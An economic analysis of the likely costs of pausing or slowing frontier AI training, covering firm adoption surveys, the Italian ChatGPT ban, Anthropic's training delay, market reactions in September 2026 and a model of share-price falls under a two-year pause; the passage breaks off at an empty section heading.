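If frontier training stopped tomorrow, people could still spread, adapt and build on existing models. The economic loss would be small at first if most of AI's value over the next few years comes from that work, but large if it comes from abilities that no model has yet. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) describes a useful test case in which everyone can download models as good as today's best, retrain them lightly, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them, but nobody trains a stronger one. Charlie_Guthmann asks how much growth the world would lose over one year or five, and had not seen a great analysis of the question.

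Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks in the United States and people used it for about a tenth of those, so it was doing about 1.4 per cent of all tasks. In their substantial scenario for 2030, AI could affect 30 per cent of tasks and people use it for 40 per cent of those, so it does 12 per cent of all tasks. If AI's abilities froze at their mid-2026 level but use still rose to 40 per cent, AI would do 5.6 per cent of tasks. That is about two-fifths of the gain in the scenario, and the other three-fifths would need better models. If abilities improved as in the scenario but use stayed at a tenth, AI would do only 3 per cent of tasks, so wider use alone adds more than better models alone. This split is crude, because people also use a model more when it gets better.

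### What firms have gained so far

Most firms that use AI have not yet seen it change their productivity. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels that central banks run. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had made no difference to productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. (The first version of the paper, in February, gave this figure as "over 80%".) The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

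They expected a larger productivity gain over the next three years, averaging 1.4 per cent overall and 2.25 per cent in the United States. They were not asked how much of it they expected to come from models that did not exist yet.

The survey may miss small gains, since staff can finish reports sooner without the firm selling more. A firm may also count as "using AI" when it uses it very little. A US government survey that asked different questions found that only 18 per cent of businesses were using AI in December 2025.

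National statistics are consistent with this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they still think large and lasting effects are likely.

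*The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma 2025) breaks down recent growth in American output per hour by source. More and better equipment added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in the 2010s and about 0.9 points a year from 2023. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra equipment and better-skilled workers can't explain, improved only modestly. This is what we would expect if the economy had bought a lot of new equipment, some of it for AI, but hadn't yet learned to get much more out of it.

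EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026) reports the results of a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. In the survey, 44 per cent said their organisations were scaling AI across the business, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. The share who credited AI with any rise in operating earnings stayed at about 37 per cent, although 80 per cent said it had made them personally more productive. Only 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of their organisation's earnings to AI and reported significant value from it.

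So adoption rose during a year in which models improved, but the share of firms earning more from AI did not. That supports the view that something other than a lack of new models is limiting firms' gains. However, nearly all of this evidence dates from June 2026 or earlier. Amodei thinks AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about summer 2026, so the newest models may already be worth more than the surveys suggest.

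### Why the gains lag behind the tools

AI usually helps in experiments. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reviews studies in which it made people 14 to 40 per cent more productive at particular tasks. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, those with an AI assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour, and novices resolved 35 per cent more. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked 25 per cent faster with GPT-4 on tasks suited to it. Firms would have had GPT-4 even if every laboratory had followed the 2023 letter. Three years later, most firms had still not turned such gains into higher sales per employee.

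Electricity followed a similar course. Factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but American productivity growth didn't pick up until the 1920s. Sytsma explains that early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The large gains came once owners rearranged the machines to suit the work, which they could do because power no longer had to come from one central shaft.

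Firms that use AI face the same kind of job. Nearly three-quarters of the high-earning firms in McKinsey's survey had substantially redesigned how they work, against about a quarter of the others, though the redesign may not have caused their higher earnings. Redesign also lowers measured productivity before raising it, because a firm that spends a year retraining staff and rewriting procedures records the expense at once and the benefit later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

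How much a firm loses when a model is delayed depends on whether it can prepare before the model arrives. Suppose a hospital needs three years to reorganise its records and retrain its staff, and can plug in whichever model is best at the end. The hospital then loses nothing if a model arrives in the second year instead of the first. But if it can't plan the new way of working until it knows what the model can do, a year's delay to the model sets the whole reorganisation back a year.

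Some of the lag also comes from faults in the models, and better models would shorten it. Hazan cites a 2026 study by the software company Workday in which people spent 37 to 40 per cent of the time AI had saved them on checking and correcting its work. If an AI assistant saves someone ten hours a week and they spend four of those hours checking and correcting its work, the net gain is six hours. A more reliable model that halved that time would raise the net gain to eight hours without any reorganisation of work.

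### What only newer models can do

If the Federal Reserve economists are right, the loss from a permanent pause prompted by the 2023 letter would hardly have appeared in national productivity figures by mid-2026. But nobody would have had AI agents that could do useful work alone, and some research results would not exist.

The clearest cases of gains that depend on new frontier models are in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues mention the apparent resolution in 2026 of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. No amount of reorganisation would have got such a result out of GPT-4. But the result adds almost nothing to this year's output. If it leads to anything of economic value, that will come years from now, and so would the cost of having delayed it.

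Biology is a less clear case. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has become a standard example of AI speeding up research, and the Federal Reserve economists cite it too. But AlphaFold is a specialised system that predates ChatGPT. A rule that restricted only the most capable general models could leave AlphaFold's successors unrestricted. The effect on biology would depend on the rule's wording and on how much biologists come to rely on general models to plan experiments and read the literature.

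Newer models seem to have changed whether AI helps software developers at all. In a randomised trial in early 2025, the research organisation METR found that 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. In February 2026 METR said that later results suggested AI might now be speeding developers up, but it couldn't estimate by how much because of which developers and tasks had ended up in the study. By the summer, 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it with AI coding agents, a choice that firms could rarely have made with only a 2023 chatbot.

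Frontier research also makes existing abilities cheaper. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times more efficient each year. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs limited their use of AI. A halt on research as well as large training runs would therefore also slow the spread of AI, because prices would fall more slowly. A narrower rule could avoid much of this. The test case that Charlie_Guthmann describes lets companies keep making data centres more efficient, and Larsen and Dean would take computing power from research on new capabilities and give much of it to customers.

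The case for new models is therefore strong in science and software, and weaker in the offices where most people use AI. A short delay would mostly hurt science and software, but a long one would also hurt offices as firms ran out of improvements to make with the models they had.

### When governments took AI away

Governments have sometimes blocked AI tools that people were already using, and these cases give some idea of the cost of losing access. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to them.

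*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, an early finding that attracted attention because of its size. The fall was only in releases of finished versions of programs, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 per cent of these users released something on a normal day, and the figure was about 1.2 percentage points lower on those two days. Broader measures of their work showed no significant change.

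The same two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that paper a year later with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users over four working days before the ban and four after it, and compared the change in Italy with the change over the same days in Austria, France and Spain. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of the code Italians produced, but they resolved fewer reported bugs and other issues. The chance that a user closed at least one issue on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4 per cent.

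Less experienced programmers, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that novices had been losing time to mistakes they couldn't spot. In a separate study of 517 programming questions, 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. If that explanation is right, the same novices might gain a lot from a better model that was usually correct.

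The ban was also weak. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped within days. ChatGPT was four months old and few firms depended on it, so a similar ban today would do more damage.

The effect on share prices seems larger. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the shares of Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI did about 9 per cent worse during the ban than those of firms with less. Lost output can't explain a gap that wide, because a month's profit is only about half of 1 per cent of the value of a company worth 15 times its annual profit. Investors may have feared a long ban or more Italian rules, or other bad news may have hit the same firms that month.

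Investors also lost a tool. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened during the ban, most of all for firms that few analysts and few large investors followed. A later journal article by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. This is better evidence of lost work than the 9 per cent figure for share returns, because the two groups of analysts were doing the same job on the same firms and differed mainly in whether they could use ChatGPT.

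The American case involved much stronger models. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the government then restricted OpenAI's best models too. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or on a rival's, so for twenty days they lost the advantage of the best model over the next best, and they had the trouble of switching twice. Anthropic's business recovered quickly, if it suffered at all. Its revenue in July was running roughly 40 per cent above its average pace in the second quarter. However, Anthropic's revenue is weak evidence of how customers fared, and a company whose product depended on one of the two models may have suffered badly during those three weeks.

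Neither episode is a good guide to the cost of slowing the frontier, because losing a tool is more disruptive than not getting a better one. People who lose a tool have already arranged their work around it, so they have to find a substitute quickly, rewrite procedures and perhaps break promises to customers. People have little reason to hire staff or sign contracts that depend on a model that doesn't exist yet, and they can plan for a delay that a company announces in advance.

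But the loss from a withdrawal stops when access returns, while the loss from delaying new frontier models can keep growing. Suppose a firm's present model saves it 100 hours of work a month and the next would save 130. The firm would lose 100 hours and face some disruption if it went a month without the present model, but only 30 hours, with no disruption, if the next one came a month late. If the delay lasts, though, the firm may also miss the model after that, which might have saved 200 hours, without knowing how much it had lost. The Italian and American episodes are evidence only of the first kind of loss.

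Most proposals to slow the frontier try to avoid the first kind altogether. Even the strict international agreement drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would preserve access to safe current applications while halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities.

### What Anthropic's six weeks delayed

Anthropic decided to start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues in the meantime. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever Anthropic's researchers have worked out since November.

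If useful abilities are delayed by about as much as dangerous ones, the economic cost is small. In the substantial scenario, a six-week standstill across the industry costs about $140 billion a year. On that basis, a delay of two to three days would cost $7 billion to $10 billion if every company had done what Anthropic did, and less if only one had.

This estimate covers only part of what Anthropic did. Customers waiting for that Claude model may well get it six weeks late. Anthropic is also moving staff from frontier development to alignment, and a reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that such steps make the decision costlier than a simple delay. The estimate of two to three days also comes from one group's model of a process that nobody has yet observed.

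If a delay costs almost nothing because it has little effect, it also does little to postpone danger. It might still let Anthropic guard and align its model better once training starts, which could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived just as soon.

Anthropic's other experiment is to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors. This would matter more if the company kept doing it, because the wait applies to each new model and the delays would add up.

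| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The first two columns give Lifland's median estimates. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are this short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

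The middle column matters most for the economy. In the extreme growth scenario, delaying everything about AI by a year cost 12.5 per cent of output, so a four-week delay would cost about 1 per cent. That is a substantial loss, but only a society close to automating most office work would face it. The same rule would cost much less if AI improved more slowly.

### Whether rivals would pick up the gains

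Gains that one company gives up may go to another. If only Anthropic slows down, its customers can soon buy something similar elsewhere, so its shareholders bear most of the loss.

If all the American companies slow down and China doesn't, the result depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of 4 to 8 months. Until Chinese companies catch up, they have nothing better to sell than the American models already available. A halt of six weeks or three months would therefore delay gains for everyone but shift few of them to China.

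A longer halt would start to change them. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to catch up in about a year, after which anyone willing to use their models would start to receive better ones again. The world would therefore lose roughly a year of progress at the frontier, however much longer the American halt went on, while American companies would lose more each month it continued.

If American companies went at half speed while China kept up the full American pace, China would take 16 months to close an 8-month American lead, and 8 months to close a 4-month lead. Catching up would probably take somewhat longer, because slower American progress would slow China too.

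Customers would not all move at once. Many open models, which people can download and run themselves, come from China. Carollo and colleagues cite data from early 2026 in which fewer than 6 per cent of American AI users, and fewer than 6 per cent of businesses, used open models or the platforms that offer them. But open models' share has been rising fast on services that let programmers switch between models to save money. Customers of these services tend to be heavy, sophisticated users, who would probably be the first to leave if American models stopped improving. For firms and governments that refuse to use Chinese models, the gains would arrive late.

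Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as controls on chips. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown that would make the risk very small. The two positions are compatible. A lead of several months allows a delay of several months, and the main drawback of that delay is that everyone waits a little longer. A country that slows down alone for longer than that gives up sales and influence, and it gains less and less safety because the models it was worried about are then built elsewhere.

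## Would a slowdown destabilise markets?

Investors can react to a slowdown long before it delays any model. Their first big chance came on Monday 14 September 2026, when the New York exchanges opened for the first time since Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman and Musk agreed.

The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which follows companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment, fell 5.9 per cent, which Luo reports was its largest one-day fall since 1 July. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell 0.5 per cent, and Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, noted that more of its members rose than fell. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which are among the biggest buyers of chips, all gained. The closing figures below come from Choe, from 第一财经's *美股收跌* (2026) and from APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026).

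| Shares | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Corning (optical fibre) | −13.7% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Amazon | −1.3% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Microsoft | +2.0% |
| Meta | +2.7% |
| Alphabet | +3.1% |
| Adobe, Intuit and Autodesk (software) | +5.3% to +7.8% |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta (security software) | +12% to +14% |

Markets that depend more on chips did worse. South Korea's main index fell 3.3 per cent because of Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips. SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large stake in OpenAI, fell 10.7 per cent. But Altman had also just said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which would delay SoftBank's chance to sell its shares on the open market.

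Shares in Chinese AI developers fell too. 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reports that Zhipu lost 9.1 per cent in Hong Kong and MiniMax 6.5 per cent. If investors had expected an American slowdown to send customers to China, these shares should have risen. But Zhipu is a poor test, because it had announced a $5 billion fundraising the day before, and issuing new shares often pushes the price down.

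### Why chipmakers fell and their customers rose

Luria, the analyst who doubted that anything had slowed, gave Roytburg an explanation for the split. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on the ones they already have, so their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with much more cash. Nvidia has no such protection, because its revenue comes from these companies' spending.

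Caixin reported that shares in Microsoft, Google and Amazon were down by about 1 per cent before the New York exchanges opened. By mid-morning Microsoft and Google were up, and they closed higher still.

Software stocks rose for other reasons. Adobe, Intuit and similar companies had lost value earlier in the year because investors feared that AI products would replace theirs, so a slowdown would give them more time. Security stocks probably rose because Amodei warned about swarms of hacking agents, and might have risen just as much if he had not proposed a slowdown.

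How far chip sales would fall depends on what slows. 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, compares three possibilities. If a company only delays releasing a model, it has already used the chips for training and may need more for safety tests, so the delay mainly postpones revenue. If companies train less, chip demand may fall, but fewer training runs do not necessarily mean less computing power. A company that goes from four runs a year on 100,000 chips each to two runs of the same length on 200,000 chips each uses about as much computing power as before. Chip orders are seriously threatened only if the hyperscalers cut their capital expenditure, and none had done so by mid-September.

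Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, also doubted that a massive slowdown was coming, because the leading laboratories had recently committed to large new infrastructure projects. But he called the talk of slowing a considerable new risk for chipmakers, whose share prices already reflected expectations that the build-out would go extremely well. On that view, chip shares fell because their high prices left little room for disappointment.

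Investors were also worried about oil prices and interest rates that day. Brent crude neared $110 a barrel in the morning because of the war in the Middle East, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 per cent for the first time in nearly three years. Higher yields hurt technology shares in particular, because much of their value lies in distant profits, which are worth less today when safe bonds pay more. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that traders saw an 88 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate that Wednesday.

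By the close, though, Brent was up only 1 per cent on the day and the ten-year yield had risen from 4.96 to 4.98 per cent. Moves that small can't explain a 5.9 per cent fall in chip shares. But they make the 0.5 per cent fall in the S&P 500 hard to interpret, since a change in oil prices could account for much of it. The gap between chipmakers and hyperscalers is better evidence of what investors thought about a slowdown, because both groups faced the same oil price and interest rates.

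### From the September fall to the October peak

Before the exchanges opened, market watchers quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) correctly predicted that any weakness in chip shares might be brief, because customers wanted more chips than the industry could make. On 15 September Nvidia rose 0.6 per cent while Microsoft fell 1.6 per cent and Alphabet 1.3 per cent, according to 第一财经's *龙头科技股以跌为主* (2026). The Nasdaq, an American index with many technology companies, was at a new high by 22 September, according to a headline listed in 每日经济新闻's *美股“科技七巨头”盘初涨跌不一，英伟达跌0.22%* (2026). In the week to 25 September, chip shares surged and software shares sank (Holloway, 2026, *The Weekly Close*), the reverse of the pattern on the 14th.

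On 28 September, the S&P 500 closed 0.3 per cent above its level before the calls for a slowdown and the Nasdaq closed 1.9 per cent above, based on closing prices in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026). Both had held up even though the ten-year Treasury yield had reached 5.25 per cent, its highest since 2007.

Investors may have bought chip shares again because they decided that no real slowdown was coming, so their buying is not evidence that a slowdown would be harmless to markets. Trump had rejected a slowdown before trading began on 14 September, and no government imposed a limit in the weeks that followed.

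The S&P 500 peaked in early October. Forecasts in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) suggest it was about 6 per cent lower a month later. The worst news during that month was about companies spending too much on AI. Alphabet's shares fell about 12 per cent on 29 October, their worst day on record, after it reported that its cash flow had fallen further below zero and that it would continue with its huge spending plans. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) describes investors as nervous about whether the AI boom would last. Six weeks before that fall, Alphabet's shares had gained 3 per cent on a day when investors thought it might be able to spend less.

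The next test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. The company's shares had traded publicly only since 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). After the announcement, they opened about 7 per cent higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up more than 15 per cent (金融界, 2026, *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声*).

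The delay probably didn't cause that rise. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption. The company was about to publish a more modest theoretical result, an algorithm that would need a quantum computer to run. Its shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, and new shares swing a lot. Still, if investors had thought that a six-week delay would badly damage Anthropic, a 15 per cent gain would be very surprising.

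### How a binding pause would spread

All of these announcements were voluntary, and most were vague. A law or treaty that stopped frontier training for a year or two would have larger effects. It could affect the wider economy through investment, household wealth and debt.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are on course to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 total. Forecasters expect about $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. A pause would not end all this spending, because the same data centres also run finished models for customers. The research firm Bernstein argued in September that running models already accounts for more chip demand than training, and that chips are scarce. If so, customers would quickly take up much of the computing power freed from training. But the companies are also building for the demand they expect from better models in 2028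 and beyond, and a long pause would make much of that construction pointless.

Suppliers would feel a cut at different times. Makers of optical links are very exposed because they depend on each new cluster of chips being larger than the last. Corning's fall in September is consistent with this. Makers of transformers and gas turbines would feel a cut later, since their customers place orders years ahead.

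The direct effect on American output would be smaller than the drop in spending, because much of the equipment is imported. The economist Menzie Chinn has made this point about the AI boom. GDP counts what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and then subtract imports. If a data centre costs $10 billion and $6 billion of that pays for imported chips and servers, building it adds only $4 billion to American GDP. Cancelling it removes that $4 billion, and foreign exporters lose the other $6 billion in sales.

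Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at the research firm Capital Economics, expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall by about 10 per cent in 2028, with or without any policy to slow AI. A 10 per cent fall from $1 trillion would be $100 billion, or about 0.3 per cent of American GDP, but Redwood estimates that it might reduce GDP by only 0.1 per cent. On the same ratio, a pause that halved investment would directly reduce American GDP by about 0.5 per cent. Asian suppliers would suffer far more. Even under Redwood's mild forecast, growth in 2027 would be about 3 percentage points lower in Taiwan and 1 point lower in South Korea.

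Household wealth may matter more than investment. People tend to spend more when their shares rise, even if they never sell any, and to cut back when prices fall. Redwood estimates that the rise in American share prices over the past year lifted GDP by about 0.4 per cent, and that a fall in the market would reduce it by a similar amount.

Another estimate is that share wealth drove about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025. Consumption is roughly two-thirds of GDP, so if it grew by 2.5 per cent, half of that growth would be worth about 0.8 per cent of GDP, twice Redwood's figure. Economists can't directly observe why people spend, so estimates of this kind vary a lot.

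Debt could turn a fall in share prices into a crisis. A company that pays for data centres out of its profits can stop building, but a company that borrowed the money still has to repay it. Until recently the hyperscalers mostly paid from their profits, but in one week of October 2026, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by issuing shares, and Musk said SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 had already cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that losses on these loans could threaten financial stability if share prices fell sharply.

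The weakest borrowers are the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing power. Their borrowing costs had already risen sharply by October. Suppose a neocloud puts up $2 billion of its own money and borrows $8 billion to build a data centre. If a pause lowers the price of renting computing power and the centre's value falls to $7 billion, the owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. After such losses, lenders may refuse to finance later projects, even those unrelated to frontier training.

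The AI Futures Project's quotas would make computing power cheaper, which would help customers but hurt anyone who had borrowed to build a data centre. A full shutdown of the chips would hurt those borrowers more, because they would earn nothing.

The three effects would also reinforce one another. Lower share prices would make it harder for a company like Meta to raise money by issuing shares, so it would build less. That would reduce its suppliers' profits and push their share prices down further.

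Redwood still doesn't expect a major downturn. She points out that recessions have sometimes followed investment booms, as in the early 2000s, but a fall in investment has generally not been enough to cause one by itself. Firms would also keep adopting AI using existing data centres, and she thinks this adoption will raise American productivity by about 1 per cent a year for several years.

Redwood's forecast is reassuring about a gradual slowdown. If a pause halved AI investment and share prices fell about as much as she expects, the combined loss would be roughly 0.9 per cent of GDP, which is painful but smaller than a normal year's growth. A law that stopped training overnight might cost more, because these figures assume that lenders stay calm. Redwood also expects investment to adjust to a sustainable pace over time, not all at once.

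### A model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, who writes the investment blog Bayesian Investor, has modelled how a binding pause would affect share prices. He wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how much political opposition a pause would face. In the model, an international agency strictly limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 per cent and AI's abilities improve at a fifth of the normal speed. When the pause ends, progress resumes under moderate regulation at half its unregulated speed.

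The S&P 500 falls by 27.8 per cent at once, which wipes out about $20 trillion. A year later it is still 17.6 per cent below its starting point.

| Group | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chipmakers | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Makers of AI applications | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | −12.0% | −0.6% |

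Companies outside AI account for more than half of the recovery. McCluskey assumes their share prices fall mainly because frightened investors sell everything for a while, and because some investors who borrowed to buy shares have to sell to repay their lenders.

How far the S&P 500 falls depends mostly on how central AI is to economic growth and how much of AI's near-term value requires new frontier training. The table shows the immediate change in the index for each combination.

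| | Little of the value needs new training | About half needs it | Most needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is one technology among several** | −18.9% | −22.5% | −25.0% |
| **AI is important** | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
| **AI is the main driver of growth** | −24.6% | −31.8% | −35.9% |

In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, about three-fifths of the gain by 2030 would depend on better models. That share lies between the middle and right-hand columns.

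The length of the pause hardly affects the size of the fall, which is 27.5 per cent for a one-year pause and 29.6 per cent for a four-year pause. This is because AI companies lose almost all of the revenue after the pause ends. In the model, a two-year pause costs them about $1.8 trillion in 2028 and 2029, less than half of 1 per cent of the revenue they lose by 2040. In 2040 alone they lose $175 trillion, because progress has been slower ever since the pause ended.

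In the model, then, the losses come mainly from the rules that follow the pause. If AI progresses at 75 per cent of its unregulated speed afterwards, the immediate fall is 24.5 per cent instead of 27.8, and at 30 per cent it is 30.3. McCluskey doesn't report a case in which investors are sure that full speed will return, but they would presumably lose much less. A government that wanted to limit the damage to markets should therefore worry less about whether a pause lasts one year or two than about whether investors believe its promise to end it.

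The model also depends on a huge boom. Without a pause, economic growth rises gradually to 30 per cent a year by 2040, when AI companies earn $200 trillion a year, more than six times the size of today's American economy. McCluskey presents this as what investors will expect by 2028, not strictly as his own forecast. If, when a pause begins, investors doubt double-digit growth as much as Moll and Imas do, share prices will be based far less on an expected boom, and investors will have less to lose.

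Some of McCluskey's assumptions reduce the damage he projects. He expects robotics to continue almost as before. He also expects interest rates in 2029 to be about 7 per cent with a pause and 11 per cent without one, because a pause would reduce competition among companies to borrow. Lower rates support share prices. Finally, he assumes that prices before the pause are not a bubble. If they are, a pause could set off a larger fall, although some of that fall would have come anyway.

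The market moves on 14 September allow a rough check of McCluskey's estimates. If the calls for a slowdown had made investors think his pause was 10 percentage points more likely, chip shares should have fallen by about 5.6 per cent, hyperscalers by 3.4 per cent and the S&P 500 by 2.8 per cent. Chip shares did fall by about that much, but the S&P 500 fell by only 0.5 per cent, and Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose.

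The mismatch suggests that investors in September valued the hyperscalers differently from McCluskey's model, but it doesn't refute the model, because they were thinking about pacing, which is much milder than McCluskey's pause. In the model, the hyperscalers lose a share of an enormous future market, whereas on Luria's account they save money on data centres. Luria's account fits the prices of September 2026 better, but McCluskey's could fit better in 2028 if AI has far exceeded expectations by then. In that case, a pause would do more damage to markets the later it came, because share prices would reflect higher hopes.

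A common objection to McCluskey's model is that investors who sold AI shares would put their money into other companies, so the overall market would hardly fall. The objection has some merit. Software shares rose on 14 September while chip shares fell, and cheaper borrowing after a pause would help builders, factories and other borrowers. In the model, companies outside AI recover almost fully within a year but never gain from the pause, which may be too pessimistic.

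But the market as a whole could still fall. When one investor sells a share, another buys it, so the sale doesn't move money out of AI companies and into others. The price falls because buyers expect lower profits. Other companies become more valuable only if their own prospects improve or interest rates fall, and neither would necessarily make up for the profits AI companies had lost.

### Paper losses and lost output

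Share prices and output measure different things, so a $20 trillion fall in share prices is not equivalent to losing two-thirds of a year's American output. If a large cloud company cancels a $10 billion order for chips that would have cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker loses $6 billion of profit, but whether society loses anything depends on what the chips would have been used for.

If the chips would have provided services worth $12 billion, the hyperscaler also gives up a profit of $2 billion, and the total loss is $8 billion. If the services would have been worth only $3 billion, the hyperscaler avoids a loss of $7 billion. The chipmaker's shareholders are still $6 billion worse off, but society is $1 billion better off because the workers and materials can go to something more useful. Chip shares would fall in both cases, so their price on 14 September doesn't show whether slowing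 AI would make the economy poorer.

When share prices fall because useful AI will arrive later, the loss is real, but adding it to estimates of lost growth would count it twice. In the substantial scenario, a one-year delay would cost $1.2 trillion a year. Part of that is profit that shareholders would have received, and the fall in share prices is today's value of those missing profits.

The additional cost of disrupted markets is the output lost because people and equipment stand idle. If electricians leave a cancelled data centre on Friday and start work on a hospital on Monday, very little output is lost. But if their employer goes bankrupt, and local banks stop lending to the hospital because they have lost money on data centres, the loss may last for years.

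The wealth effect can do the same kind of damage. If American households bore $15 trillion of McCluskey's $20 trillion fall, and each cut its yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar it had lost, spending would drop by $450 billion a year. That is about 1.5 per cent of GDP, or most of a normal year's growth. Some of the shops and restaurants that lost customers would lay off staff. A central bank could offset some of the fall in spending by cutting interest rates, unless inflation was still too high. In September 2026, with oil above $100 a barrel and traders expecting rates to rise, it would have had less room to cut.

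Even a paper loss can have political effects. McCluskey expects the market reaction to a moderately effective pause to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken it, although he also expects worries about jobs to create strong support for a pause. A government might introduce a pause and then abandon it after share prices fall for a month. Investors would have suffered most of the shock by then, but researchers would have gained almost no time to make AI safer.

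### Could a slowdown deflate a bubble early?

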